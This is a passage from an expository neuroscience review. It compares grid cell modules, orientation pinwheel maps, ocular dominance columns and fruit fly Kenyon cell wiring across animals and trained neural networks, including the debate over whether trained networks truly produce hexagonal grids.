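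This small variation may be useful. When all lattices in a module are exact copies, positions one spacing apart are indistinguishable. When the spacings differ slightly, the lattices shift relative to one another across the environment, so each position has a more distinctive combination of active cells. In simulations, Redman and colleagues could estimate an animal's position more accurately from a single module with realistic variation than from a perfectly uniform one. Artificial networks trained on path integration had a comparable spread of spacings and orientations without being designed to.

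The electrical properties of cells also differ between animals. Pastoll, Garden and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells*, recorded from 836 stellate cells in brain slices from 27 mice. Stellate cells are abundant in the layer where grid cells are most common. Several of their electrical properties change from the top of the region to the bottom, as grid spacing does, so researchers had suggested that these properties set the spacing. If so, they should change in steps, because grid spacing does. Pastoll and colleagues found that they changed continuously, which suggests that modules arise from the circuit rather than from the electrical properties of single cells.

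The mice also differed from one another. Position in the brain explained 38% of the variance in the current needed to make a cell fire, while position and the identity of the mouse together explained 65%. The differences between mice were about as large as the change from the top of the region to the middle. Housing in a larger cage altered a few properties, but differences between mice remained after the researchers accounted for housing. The researchers did not record grid cells in these mice, so it is unknown whether mice with unusual stellate cells also have unusual grid spacings.

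### Why networks trained on position form hexagons

In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks on path integration and reported grid-like units. A recurrent network passes its activity back to itself at each step, so it can keep a running estimate of position. Cueva and Wei obtained mostly square lattices, while Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal ones. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, then reported grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

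Claims that a trained network has grid cells depend on what counts as grid-like. Researchers usually calculate a grid score, which measures how well a unit's firing map matches itself after a 60-degree rotation. Smoothed random noise sometimes scores highly by chance. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed noise.

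Sorscher and colleagues then trained a simpler network that did produce regular hexagons. As a simulated animal wandered around a square arena, the network received its velocity at each step and had to output the activity of a set of simulated place cells. Each place cell's activity had a centre-surround shape, high at one location and below the baseline in a ring around it. The network's internal units could not have negative activity, just as neurons cannot have negative firing rates.

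The units formed square lattices when the targets were broad and had no surround. Adding the surround made the patterns irregular, and requiring nonnegative activity as well made them hexagonal. Sorscher and colleagues found the same sequence in three architectures, including one that had no velocity input and did no path integration. In that network, the connections, not the activity, had to be nonnegative.

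Their theory explains these results by considering a single unit. Let P be a table of the target activity, with a row for each position and a column for each simulated place cell. Let g be the unit's firing map, a list of its activity at each position. Training approximately solves

minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1,

where σ(g) is a penalty for negative activity. The first term measures how badly the unit's map reproduces the targets. It is smallest when g follows the pattern that accounts for the most variation in P, known as the top principal component.

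If the target cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, the principal components are approximately waves, or parallel stripes of high and low activity. The shape of the targets determines which stripe width is best. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) target of width s, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to exp(−s²k²/2). This is greatest at k = 0, which means no stripes at all. A difference-of-Gaussians target subtracts a broader bell from a narrower one to create the surround. If the broader bell is twice as wide and both have the same total volume, the strength is proportional to

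exp(−s²k²/2) − exp(−2s²k²).

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again. The peak corresponds to stripes that repeat about every 6.5 s, so wider targets produce wider grids.

The peak fixes the width of the stripes but not their direction, so waves in every direction do equally well, as does any mixture of them. If the stripes are wide compared with the arena, only a few waves fit, mostly parallel to the walls, and they add up to a square lattice. If the stripes are narrow, many waves fit, and a typical mixture is irregular.

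The penalty for negative activity determines which of these mixtures is favored. Two waves of height 1 at right angles add up to a square lattice whose values run from −2 to 2. Three waves with directions 120 degrees apart can add up to a hexagonal lattice whose values run from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal lattice has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so it loses least when activity cannot be negative.

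The trained networks also resembled brains in the shape of their activity. If each unit's activity is one coordinate, as in the population codes described earlier, the network's stable patterns lie roughly on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Researchers have found the same shape in recordings of real grid cells. The outgoing connections of individual units showed little structure, but when Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units by phase and averaged their connections, they found a centre-surround pattern like the one in attractor models built by hand.

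### Do grids emerge, or do modellers build them in?

Sorscher and colleagues presented their results as evidence that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate under simple, biologically plausible constraints. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that the modellers' choices had produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, learning rules, targets and seeds. Most of the networks learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8.

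Whether grids formed depended mainly on the training target. Networks trained to output plain coordinates or Gaussian place cells did not form them. Grids appeared with a particular centre-surround target, a difference of softmaxes, which is similar to a difference of Gaussians but normalised. The earlier papers had described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids formed.

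The share of the 11,000 networks with grids does not estimate how often grids should emerge in general, because it depends on which settings the researchers varied. But they concentrated on settings close to those already known to produce grids, so their search should have favoured grids. Several of their other findings do not depend on this share:

- The width of the target set the grid spacing, so the networks did not predict the spacing independently.
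- Almost every network formed a single module, whereas rats have several.
- With difference-of-Gaussians targets in the range where the theory allows lattices, only one run in 1,086 did as well as the networks trained on softmaxes. Two other runs that differed only in their seed failed.
- When the target place cells varied in size and number of fields, as real place cells do, the networks estimated position just as well but formed no grids.

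The failure with different seeds matters most for universality. Three networks with the same architecture, task and settings all solved the task, but only one had grid cells. Under these conditions, networks differed in whether they had hexagonal coding at all, whereas all rats have it and differ only in the grid's dimensions.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe and answer a reply from Sorscher's group. By their account, Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory had already explained the failures. Sorscher's group also reported that grids were robust to changes in target width, and included new code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices.

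Schaeffer and colleagues answered that Sorscher's group had tested widths only from 11 to 13 cm in its reply. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 cm, grids disappeared at some widths, even in networks as large as those of Sorscher's group. The group's new code used a different architecture that randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. Reducing or removing this step eliminated the lattices without harming path integration. They also reported that networks with nonnegative activity formed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although nonnegativity should favour hexagons according to the theory.

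The two sides agree on much of the mathematics. A centre-surround target favours one spatial frequency, which supplies most of what a hexagonal lattice needs, but it does not contain the lattice, so the modellers did not simply train networks to copy grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington do not think that sensitivity to settings is fatal to the theory, because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the targets a more serious problem. Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and there is no evidence that the brain's grid cells depend on centre-surround place cells.

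The dispute also raised doubts about linear mapping as a test of similarity. Another group had used trained networks to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the networks predicted them nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that such networks had few grid cells and only one module. They suggested that a network with more varied activity gives the regression more patterns to combine, so it fits better whether or not its units resemble neurons. Among the types of network they compared, those with more independent dimensions of activity predicted the mouse data better. Other groups found similar correlations for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that a correlation is not yet strong evidence for their explanation. But if their explanation is right, a network can match a brain well under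 a linear mapping without sharing the brain's most distinctive feature.

### What path integration and nonlinear decoding add

Hexagons can form without path integration, but Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration aligns the lattices. In models that only have to encode position efficiently, the orientations of any hexagonal units that form fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, whereas each real module has a single orientation. If efficient coding were the only goal, differing orientations would be an advantage, because one cell could then distinguish positions that evoke the same response in another.

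Path integration favours alignment because the same movement must update the code in the same way everywhere. Several models express this as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x,

where g(x) now lists the activity of all units at x, and W is a matrix that depends only on the step Δx. This condition limits the code to a small number of waves. Together with a requirement to encode position and a limit on activity, it leads to units whose lattices are shifted copies of one another, as in a real module. Recurrent networks show the same effect: the requirement to encode position produces hexagons, and adding path integration aligns them.

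Several modules become the best code only when the measure of how well the code distinguishes positions is nonlinear. A linear measure keeps rewarding the network for moving apart positions that it already distinguishes well. Dorrell and colleagues proposed a penalty for each pair of positions x and x′ that is proportional to

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ here sets how far apart two responses must be to count as distinct. Identical responses incur a penalty of 1. At a distance of 3σ the penalty is already down to 0.01, so there is almost nothing to gain by separating them further. The network gains most by separating positions that it still confuses. In a single module, these are positions one spacing apart, and a second module with a different spacing can distinguish them.

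Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for a small number of nonnegative units under each combination of requirements:

| | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells with one field each | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

When there were more units than positions to distinguish, place cells with one field each were best in all four cases. The grid code therefore solves path integration when units are limited, and is unnecessary in a network with plenty of them. This may help explain why so many of the 11,000 networks solved the task without grids, although those networks also differed from the models in other ways.

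Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the field largely agrees on this combination of path integration, accurate nonlinear coding and biological limits. They are not neutral, since their own model is one of only two they know of in which several modules emerge as the best possible code. The other, by Schaeffer and colleagues, is a recurrent network with the same nonlinear objective and further requirements on activity and distances. Schaeffer and colleagues had criticized the earlier networks and still arrived at a similar combination, which is better evidence than either model alone.

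But similar firing patterns can come from different mechanisms. Alongside ordinary grid cells, rats have cells that fire on a grid only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, these cells shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves, and connections estimated from recordings match that arrangement. Standard recurrent networks trained on path integration seem to work differently. They rely mostly on units whose fields form parallel bands, and they can still path-integrate without their grid units. The networks and brains therefore share part of a representation but not the algorithm that uses it.

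### Which parts of the grid code vary

Thousands of networks path-integrate without grids, so the task alone does not determine the grid code. But the task combined with a limited number of cells, nonnegative activity and the need to distinguish many positions appears to fix the code's general form: hexagonal lattices, aligned within a module, and several modules with different spacings. The grid codes of all 15 rats studied by Stensola and colleagues had this form.

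The same requirements constrain the spacings much less. In principle, a rat whose smallest module repeats every 40 cm can navigate as well as one whose smallest module repeats every 48 cm, provided the other modules fit. The ratio of spacings between modules is somewhat more constrained, since very small ratios waste cells, but individual pairs of modules still vary widely. Within one rat, the spacings may not be free to vary at all, since the two hemispheres agreed closely. In most of the trained networks, the modeller sets the spacing through the width of the targets. Two such networks with different seeds may therefore have more similar spacings than two rats, for a reason that has little to do with path integration.

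Some of the usual tests of similarity fail when grid cells vary in this way. Suppose a cell with a spacing of 40 cm in one rat and a cell with a spacing of 48 cm in another both fire at the same corner of a room. Along a shared axis of their lattices, the first cell also fires 120 cm from that corner, halfway between two fields of the second. One-to-one matching would find no good partner for either cell in a large room. A linear mapping between the two modules would also fail, because any weighted sum of lattices that repeat every 40 cm also repeats every 40 cm. Their similarity structures differ too, since positions 40 cm apart along that axis produce the same activity in one module and different activity in the other. The two rats still organise space by the same rule, but an experimenter can see this only by describing each module by its spacing, orientation and phases.

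## Orientation tuning and its map in visual cortex

In cats, ferrets and monkeys, orientation-tuned cells in the primary visual cortex form an orderly map across the cortical surface, in which cells that prefer similar orientations lie close together. All the mammals discussed below have these tuned cells, and many species share the map's general layout, but each animal's map is unique.

### Why brains and networks detect edges

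The best-known explanation of edge detectors comes from Bruno Olshausen and David Field's *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties* (1996). They looked for the set of visual elements that would describe small patches of nature photographs most economically. Each patch is approximately a weighted sum of elements from a dictionary. In a sparse code, only a few of the weights are far from zero. Olshausen and Field searched for the dictionary that minimises

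Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ),

averaged over many patches. Here I(x) is the brightness of the patch at pixel x, φᵢ is a dictionary element and aᵢ is its weight. The first term measures how badly the weighted sum reproduces the patch. The second penalises weights that differ from zero, using a function S such as |a| or log(1 + a²), and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparseness.

The procedure starts with random elements. For each of many patches, it finds the best weights, then changes the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error. The elements gradually became short stripes of light and dark, each confined to one part of the patch and tilted at its own angle. They resembled the patterns that best activate many cells in the visual cortex.

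Without the penalty, many dictionaries would work equally well, because the weights can compensate for any reversible mixing of the elements. One standard choice is the principal components, which would be waves that cover the whole patch, for much the same reason that waves appeared in the theory of grid cells. The penalty favours edges because objects have continuous outlines, so a small patch often contains a single edge or none. An edge-shaped element can describe a single sharp edge with one large weight, while waves need many weights to do so.

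Artificial networks learn similar filters even when they aren't trained to produce a sparse code. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to name the objects in photographs. Many of the 96 filters in its first layer were striped edge detectors, and most of the others responded to blobs of colour. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted that such filters regularly appear under different training objectives. They wrote that a researcher who gets anything else from natural images will suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

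Edge detectors are therefore one of the clearest examples of a feature that brains and networks share. But the objective constrains the kind of filter more than the exact set of filters. Natural images have similar statistics after a small shift, so a dictionary of edge filters that were all moved by one pixel would meet the objective about equally well.

Orientation tuning is another case of degeneracy, this time between species, because different species produce the same tuning with different circuits. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* (Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues, 2015) compares the circuits of several species. In cats, cells are already tuned in layer 4 of the cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive by way of the thalamus. In tree shrews, small squirrel-like relatives of primates, layer 4 cells lack this tuning, and further connections within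 the cortex produce it.

The proportion of tuned cells can be similar even in distantly related species. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (Jung, Almasi and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 195 cells in wallabies, whose ancestors separated from those of cats about 160 million years ago. About three quarters of the cells responded to oriented patterns, compared with 71% in cats measured by the same method.

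Sparse coding explains why edge detectors are useful, but not how each animal acquires them. *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development* (Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf, 2008) reviews the evidence on development. Orientation maps form even in animals raised in the dark, so learning from natural scenes cannot be the whole cause. Abnormal experience can still impair the maps, as when kittens see only stripes of one orientation. When researchers rerouted visual signals to tissue that would normally have become auditory cortex, tuned cells and an orientation map formed there too. This suggests that the tuning depends more on the input and on general rules of development than on a specialised patch of cortex.

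### Pinwheels and their density

Hubel and Wiesel found that cells lying directly above and below one another in a cat's cortex prefer similar orientations. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* recounts how optical imaging later revealed the pattern across the surface. Active regions of cortex reflect less light, so a camera can record which regions respond to stripes at each orientation. Researchers then combine these images into one number for each point x:

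z(x) = Σₖ Eₖ(x) e^(2iθₖ),

where Eₖ(x) is the activity that stripes at angle θₖ evoke. This is a complex number, which works like an arrow with a length and a direction. Half its angle gives the preferred orientation, and its length shows how selective the point is. The factor of 2 is there because an edge turned through 180 degrees is the same edge.

Preferred orientation changes smoothly across most of the map, except at pinwheels. These are the points where z is zero and zones preferring every orientation meet like the spokes of a wheel. On a small circle around a pinwheel, the preferred orientation turns through 180 degrees, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

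To compare species with different brain sizes, researchers first measure the column spacing Λ, the distance between neighbouring zones that prefer the same orientation. Λ is typically about a millimetre. Researchers then calculate pinwheel density, the average number of pinwheels in an area of Λ². Stretching a map does not change its pinwheel density, because Λ stretches with it.

Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, measured the maps of ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates. The three lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet their pinwheel densities were nearly the same, at about 3.14. Random maps with matching spatial correlations have about 3.5. Schottdorf and colleagues reanalysed these data and added cats:

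| Animals | Maps | Mean pinwheel density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrets | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Ferrets raised in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |
| Tree shrews | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galagos | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
| Cats | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |

All the normally raised groups are consistent with a pinwheel density of π. The interval for dark-reared ferrets lies just above π, so visual experience may have a small effect on the final density. The average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour was also similar across species, at about 0.36 of the column spacing.

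The agreement concerns averages, and single maps vary more. The interval for ferrets implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 between maps. Some of that spread arises because each image covers a limited area. Schottdorf and colleagues describe the standard deviation of the density in a region of area A, measured in units of Λ², as

SD(A) = c(ρ/A)^γ,

where ρ is the mean density. With their overall estimates of c = 1.05 and γ = 0.40, the standard deviation is about 1.7 for a region of area 1 and 0.5 for a region of area 20. A small piece of cortex can therefore have many more or fewer pinwheels than average without being unusual.

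### A model in which maps organise themselves

The 2008 study by Kaschube and colleagues shows how a developing cortex could arrive at a density of π without a genetic plan for each pinwheel. In their model, the map z changes over time according to

∂z/∂t = [r − (k² + ∇²)²]z + (1 − g)|z|²z − (2 − g)∫K(y − x)[z(x)|z(y)|² + ½z̄(x)z(y)²]dy,

where k = 2π/Λ and z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. The first term makes patterns with a spacing near Λ grow from a nearly unselective state, provided that r is slightly above zero. When g is below 1, the second term strengthens selectivity wherever it already exists. The third term represents suppression between distant points. Its strength follows a bell curve K of width σ, based on the long connections that link cells with similar preferences several millimetres apart.

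The equation treats all places, directions and orientations alike, so shifting or rotating a whole map, or turning every preferred orientation by the same angle, gives an equally stable map. A further symmetry ensures that every orientation appears somewhere.

When suppression reaches further than one column spacing, the stable maps are sums of n waves:

z(x) = A Σⱼ e^(i(±kⱼ·x + φⱼ)).

All the waves have the same wavelength and strength. Their directions are evenly spaced over a half-circle, but the plus or minus sign lets each wave point either way along its line. The phases φⱼ, which set how far each wave is shifted, are arbitrary. The number of waves is about 2πσ/Λ, so suppression over longer distances produces more complex maps.

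For a large number of waves, Kaschube and colleagues derived the density

ρ = π√(1 − 8ξ²/π²),

where ξ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unevenly the waves point in different directions. Even at ξ = 0.3, the density is still 3.02. As the number of waves grows, their directions balance out and ξ approaches zero, so almost every map has a density close to π. In computer-generated maps with 8 to 15 waves, the average density was between 2.9 and 3.2. With seven waves or fewer, it ranged from about 2.5 to 3.5.

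A density of π alone is weak evidence for this mechanism, since any random mixture of many waves with one wavelength and evenly distributed directions has the same density. If the wavelengths vary, a random mixture has a density of

π(1 + v),

where v is the variance of the spatial frequency divided by the square of its mean. A density of 3.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the mean. The stronger evidence is that real maps have fewer pinwheels than random maps with the same spatial correlations, along with the shared distances between neighbouring pinwheels. In the 2010 study, the model reproduced all the essential features of the layout, but only when long-range suppression dominated development.

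Other models of self-organisation do worse. In some, pinwheels of opposite kinds meet and cancel out, so their density keeps falling. In others, the pinwheels settle into a regular array, which real cortex does not have.

A popular functional explanation, that the map is a compromise between coverage and continuity, runs into the same difficulty. Coverage means that every orientation appears at every position in the visual field, and continuity means that neighbouring cells have similar preferences and so need only short connections. In *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, Keil and Wolf (2011) calculated the best maps in a standard model of this compromise, the elastic net. Under the usual settings, the best maps were either stripes without pinwheels or square arrays of pinwheels. Realistic maps appeared only at an extreme setting, where long-range suppression, rather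 than the compromise, stabilised them.

### A rival account from random wiring

A simpler theory traces the map to the retina. Some of the retina's output cells respond to light (ON cells) and others to darkness (OFF cells), and each type forms a fairly regular mosaic. If a cortical cell receives input at random from its nearest retinal cells, one ON cell and one OFF cell will often dominate that input, and the cortical cell will prefer edges at right angles to the line between them. Its preferred orientation then depends on about five cells at most, rather than on interactions among millions as in the self-organisation model.

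If both mosaics were perfect hexagonal lattices, with one rotated slightly, they would produce a moiré pattern, like two overlapping window screens. Paik and Ringach proposed that this pattern sets the layout of the orientation map. With a rotation of 7 degrees, the pattern repeats at about 8.2 times the spacing of the retinal cells.

Schottdorf and colleagues calculated that this theory predicts a pinwheel density of 2√3, or about 3.46, because each repeating unit of the moiré pattern contains the equivalent of four pinwheels and has an area of 2Λ²/√3. This density is outside the 95% interval for every species they examined.

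Real retinal mosaics are irregular, so the researchers also added disorder. Randomly moving each cell by about 30% of the lattice spacing destroyed the moiré pattern, and the map no longer had a typical column spacing. When neighbouring cells moved together, the pattern survived more disorder, but the pinwheel density stayed near 3.5 or rose. The most realistic model of the mosaics produced maps that resembled random ones and again had too many pinwheels for any plausible amount of smoothing.

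Fred Wolf is an author of both the self-organisation model and this test of its rival, and the data come largely from the same group. But the figure of 3.46 follows from geometry, and there are independent reasons to doubt the rival theory's main assumption. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) cites evidence that retinal cells are not arranged regularly enough to produce the required pattern.

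The theories also differ in when any hexagonal order should appear during development. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (II) Numerical Studies* points out that if the retina seeds the map, the order should be detectable from the start, while cells are still becoming selective. In self-organising models that end in a hexagonal pattern, that order emerges later from an irregular map. Hexagonal order in adults would therefore not be enough to confirm the retinal theory.

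### Wallabies, rodents and the limits of the shared layout

Wallabies have pinwheels, but at a lower density. Jung and colleagues measured densities from 1.95 to 2.97 in six animals, with a mean of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 2.2 to 3.0, which excludes π.

The model's assumptions may not hold in wallabies. The model treats all orientations alike, but horizontal and vertical preferences took up 65% of the wallaby map for central vision and 76% for peripheral vision. Four of the six maps came from the peripheral region, where cells with similar preferences formed long bands. The self-organisation model could also produce a density of 2.6 if the suppression had a shorter reach. This makes the wallaby result weaker evidence against the model, but it also means the model does not predict one density for all mammals.

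The wallaby also complicates the evolutionary argument. The similar pinwheel densities of ferrets and primates are evidence that independent development leads to the same solution if the two groups evolved pinwheels separately, but may reflect shared ancestry if they inherited them from a common ancestor. Keil and Wolf favour separate origins because early placental mammals had tiny brains. One fossil species had a neocortex only about 4 mm long, which would leave little room for a map whose repeating unit covers 0.4 to 1.4 square millimetres. Jung and colleagues point out that pinwheels occur in every branch of mammals studied except rodents and rabbits. They suggest that the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals may have had the genetic capacity for pinwheels, and that the ancestors of rodents and rabbits lost it.

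Rodents and rabbits show that good tuning does not require an orderly map. Most cells in their visual cortex respond best to a particular orientation, but neighbouring cells often respond best to very different ones. Neuroscientists call this a salt-and-pepper arrangement. Mice and the agouti, a large South American rodent, have small clusters of cells tuned to similar orientations but no pinwheels. Even the grey squirrel, which is active by day and has sharp vision and a well-developed visual cortex, has a salt-and-pepper arrangement.

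It is not clear why some mammals have pinwheels and others do not. Ibbotson and Jung go through the candidates:

- **Eye position:** Most species with pinwheels have forward-facing eyes, but ferrets and tree shrews have pinwheels and eyes on the sides of their heads.
- **Size of the visual cortex:** It covers 60 square millimetres in tree shrews, which have pinwheels, and 80 in rabbits, which do not.
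- **Number of cells:** Ferrets have 7.6 million cells in this area, while agoutis have 12 million and apparently no pinwheels.
- **Retinal layout:** In species with pinwheels, the density of output cells is generally more than seven times as high at the centre of the retina as at the edge. In species without them, the ratio is below four.

The retinal ratio fits best, but the evidence is a correlation across a few species, many of them closely related. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes a newer theory that attributes the differences between maps to how densely the visual system samples the visual field.

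### Why no two maps are alike

The local arrangement of preferred orientations never repeats exactly, even within one animal. Column spacing can also differ between animals, and ranged from 1.14 to 1.74 mm in the six wallabies. Similarly, grid modules in different rats have the same form but different scales.

The self-organisation model explains how maps can share a pinwheel density without sharing a layout. With 15 waves, the wave directions can combine in 612 distinct ways, and each combination allows any set of phases. Kaschube and colleagues found that these maps are all equally stable. The rules of development therefore keep pinwheel density within a narrow range, but small differences in the starting state determine where each pinwheel forms. Kaschube and colleagues tested the model by comparing map statistics because the number of possible maps makes it impractical to compare individual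 layouts.

Keil and Wolf describe another possibility, which they call frozen noise. Haphazard wiring, spontaneous activity or an animal's particular visual experiences might create the map, and some unknown process might then prevent further change. The map would not need to be the best solution to any problem. In both accounts, the individual layout depends largely on chance or history, but frozen noise does not specifically explain the shared density.

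Whether two such animals match depends on how an experimenter pairs their cells. If their maps are unrelated, cells paired by cortical location will differ in preferred orientation by 45 degrees on average, as expected by chance. But each small region contains cells tuned to every orientation, so an experimenter who pairs cells by tuning can usually find a match nearby.

Most artificial networks have no equivalent of the map. The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two filters along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Two networks can share edge detectors, as a squirrel and a cat do, without sharing any spatial arrangement of them.

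### Columns that some monkeys lack

The visual cortex can also group cells by the eye they respond to. In layer 4 of macaques, left-eye and right-eye cells form alternating stripes about 0.4 mm wide, called ocular dominance columns. According to *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, scientists first presumed that the columns served depth vision, which depends on comparing the images from the two eyes.

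In squirrel monkeys, ocular dominance columns vary far more than pinwheel density does. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Ocular dominance columns in strabismus*, examined 16 control animals and five in which they had induced a squint at one week of age. Some control animals had clear columns, while others had none. One monkey had clear columns in part of its visual cortex and none in the rest. All five animals with a squint had clear, widely spaced columns. An earlier report had concluded that a squint causes columns to form in this species, but because some control animals also had clear columns, Adams and Horton could not tell whether the squint had made any difference.

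An apparent absence of columns could be a measurement error. *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* reports ocular dominance columns in all 11 adult marmosets tested by silencing one eye and staining for genes that active neurons switch on. Earlier studies using other methods had often missed them. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* describes a similar pattern in mice, although researchers had long thought rodents lacked one.

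Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, therefore applied the gene-based method to five squirrel monkeys. They found no columns in layer 4 of any animal with either this method or an older stain for metabolic activity. The evidence is strongest for the three monkeys that had lost an eye. The other two had been injected with a nerve-blocking toxin, but the expected changes did not appear in the thalamus, so the injections may not have silenced the eye fully. The study supports the claim that some squirrel monkeys lack columns but did not reproduce the variation between animals.

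Cells can specialise in one eye without forming columns, just as cells in rodents can be tuned to orientation without forming an orderly pattern. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, recorded from layer 4 in three squirrel monkeys without columns and found that about 20% of the cells responded to only one eye. Outside this layer, cells were more likely than in macaques to respond to either eye, whether or not the monkey had columns.

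Researchers have found no visual ability that depends on ocular dominance columns, although the columns are among the most conspicuous structures in the visual cortex. No one has shown that squirrel monkeys with the columns see better than those without them. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurons in a squirrel monkey's visual cortex appeared capable of detecting depth. In *The cortical column* (2005), a review of 50 years of research, Horton and Adams concluded that the columns probably serve no purpose. But much of the evidence comes from comparing species or recording cells, so a small advantage in the monkeys with columns could have gone unnoticed.

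## Odour cells and place cells

Although orientation maps differ between cats, a cell in one cat usually has close counterparts in another. The codes for smell and place depend more on chance, which appears to determine which cells respond to which odours and locations. Even so, animals of the same species largely agree on which odours are alike.

### From receptors to Kenyon cells

The first part of a fruit fly's olfactory pathway is nearly the same in every individual. Each receptor neuron on the antennae expresses one or two of 75 receptor genes, according to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*. Neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same one of 54 glomeruli, small clusters of synapses that anatomists can recognise in any fly. About 150 projection neurons carry the signals onwards, some to the lateral horn,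 which seems to guide innate behaviour, and some to the mushroom body, where flies learn what odours mean.

The mushroom body on each side of the brain has about 2,000 Kenyon cells. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports that each cell has an average of 5.6 claw-like endings, which collect input from projection neurons. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together, and one large inhibitory neuron dampens them all, so each odour activates only a small share of the cells.

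In 2013, Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. Each cell received input from a different combination of glomeruli. The combinations looked random, with no visible relation to the glomeruli's odour tuning or to the cells' anatomy or development.

Random wiring is unlikely to produce the same cell twice. There are about 15.9 million ways to choose six glomeruli out of 50. If all were equally likely, two flies with 2,000 Kenyon cells each would share an average of only 0.25 combinations, and most pairs of flies would share none.

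Later researchers found some structure in complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, made from electron microscope images. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that projection neurons for food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) found that 39 of 52 glomeruli favoured some classes of Kenyon cell and avoided others. When the 2025 team reduced their data to the sample size Caron and colleagues had used, the wiring looked random again, so the 2013 experiment was probably too small to detect the bias.

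The bias is similar across flies, but most of the detail is random. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) compared seven mushroom bodies from four flies. The number of Kenyon cells that each glomerulus reached was similar across flies, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. In six of the seven mushroom bodies, the combinations of glomeruli that shared a Kenyon cell also differed from chance. The seventh did too when Senge ignored connections with only one synapse.

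Senge then tested whether this structure helps a model of the circuit find similar odours. He compared the real wiring with shuffled versions in which every glomerulus and Kenyon cell kept its number of connections. The real wiring gave no consistent advantage. Over a wider set of tests that included images and words, it did worse by a median of 1.6%.

Random sampling also occurs in other species and in vision. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports it in three species of fruit fly, including one with enlarged glomeruli for the smell of noni fruit. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that only 469 of 7,851 visual projection neurons provided input, directly or indirectly, to the visual Kenyon cells examined, and that those cells sampled these inputs at random. Development seems to fix which inputs are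 available but leave each cell's combination of them to chance.

### Why random wiring can produce a shared code

Suppose an odour is a list x of glomerular activities, and an animal has n cells. Cell i has a list of connection strengths wᵢ, which is one row of a matrix W. Its response is relu(wᵢ·x), meaning the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Every animal draws its own W, with each weight an independent value from a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1. One measure of how similar odours x and y are in this animal's code is the average product of the cells' responses:

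Kₙ(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ relu(wᵢ·x) relu(wᵢ·y).

As the number of cells grows, this average approaches

K(x, y) = ‖x‖‖y‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π,

where ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are the lengths of the two lists and θ is the angle between them in radians. Cho and Saul published this formula in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009).

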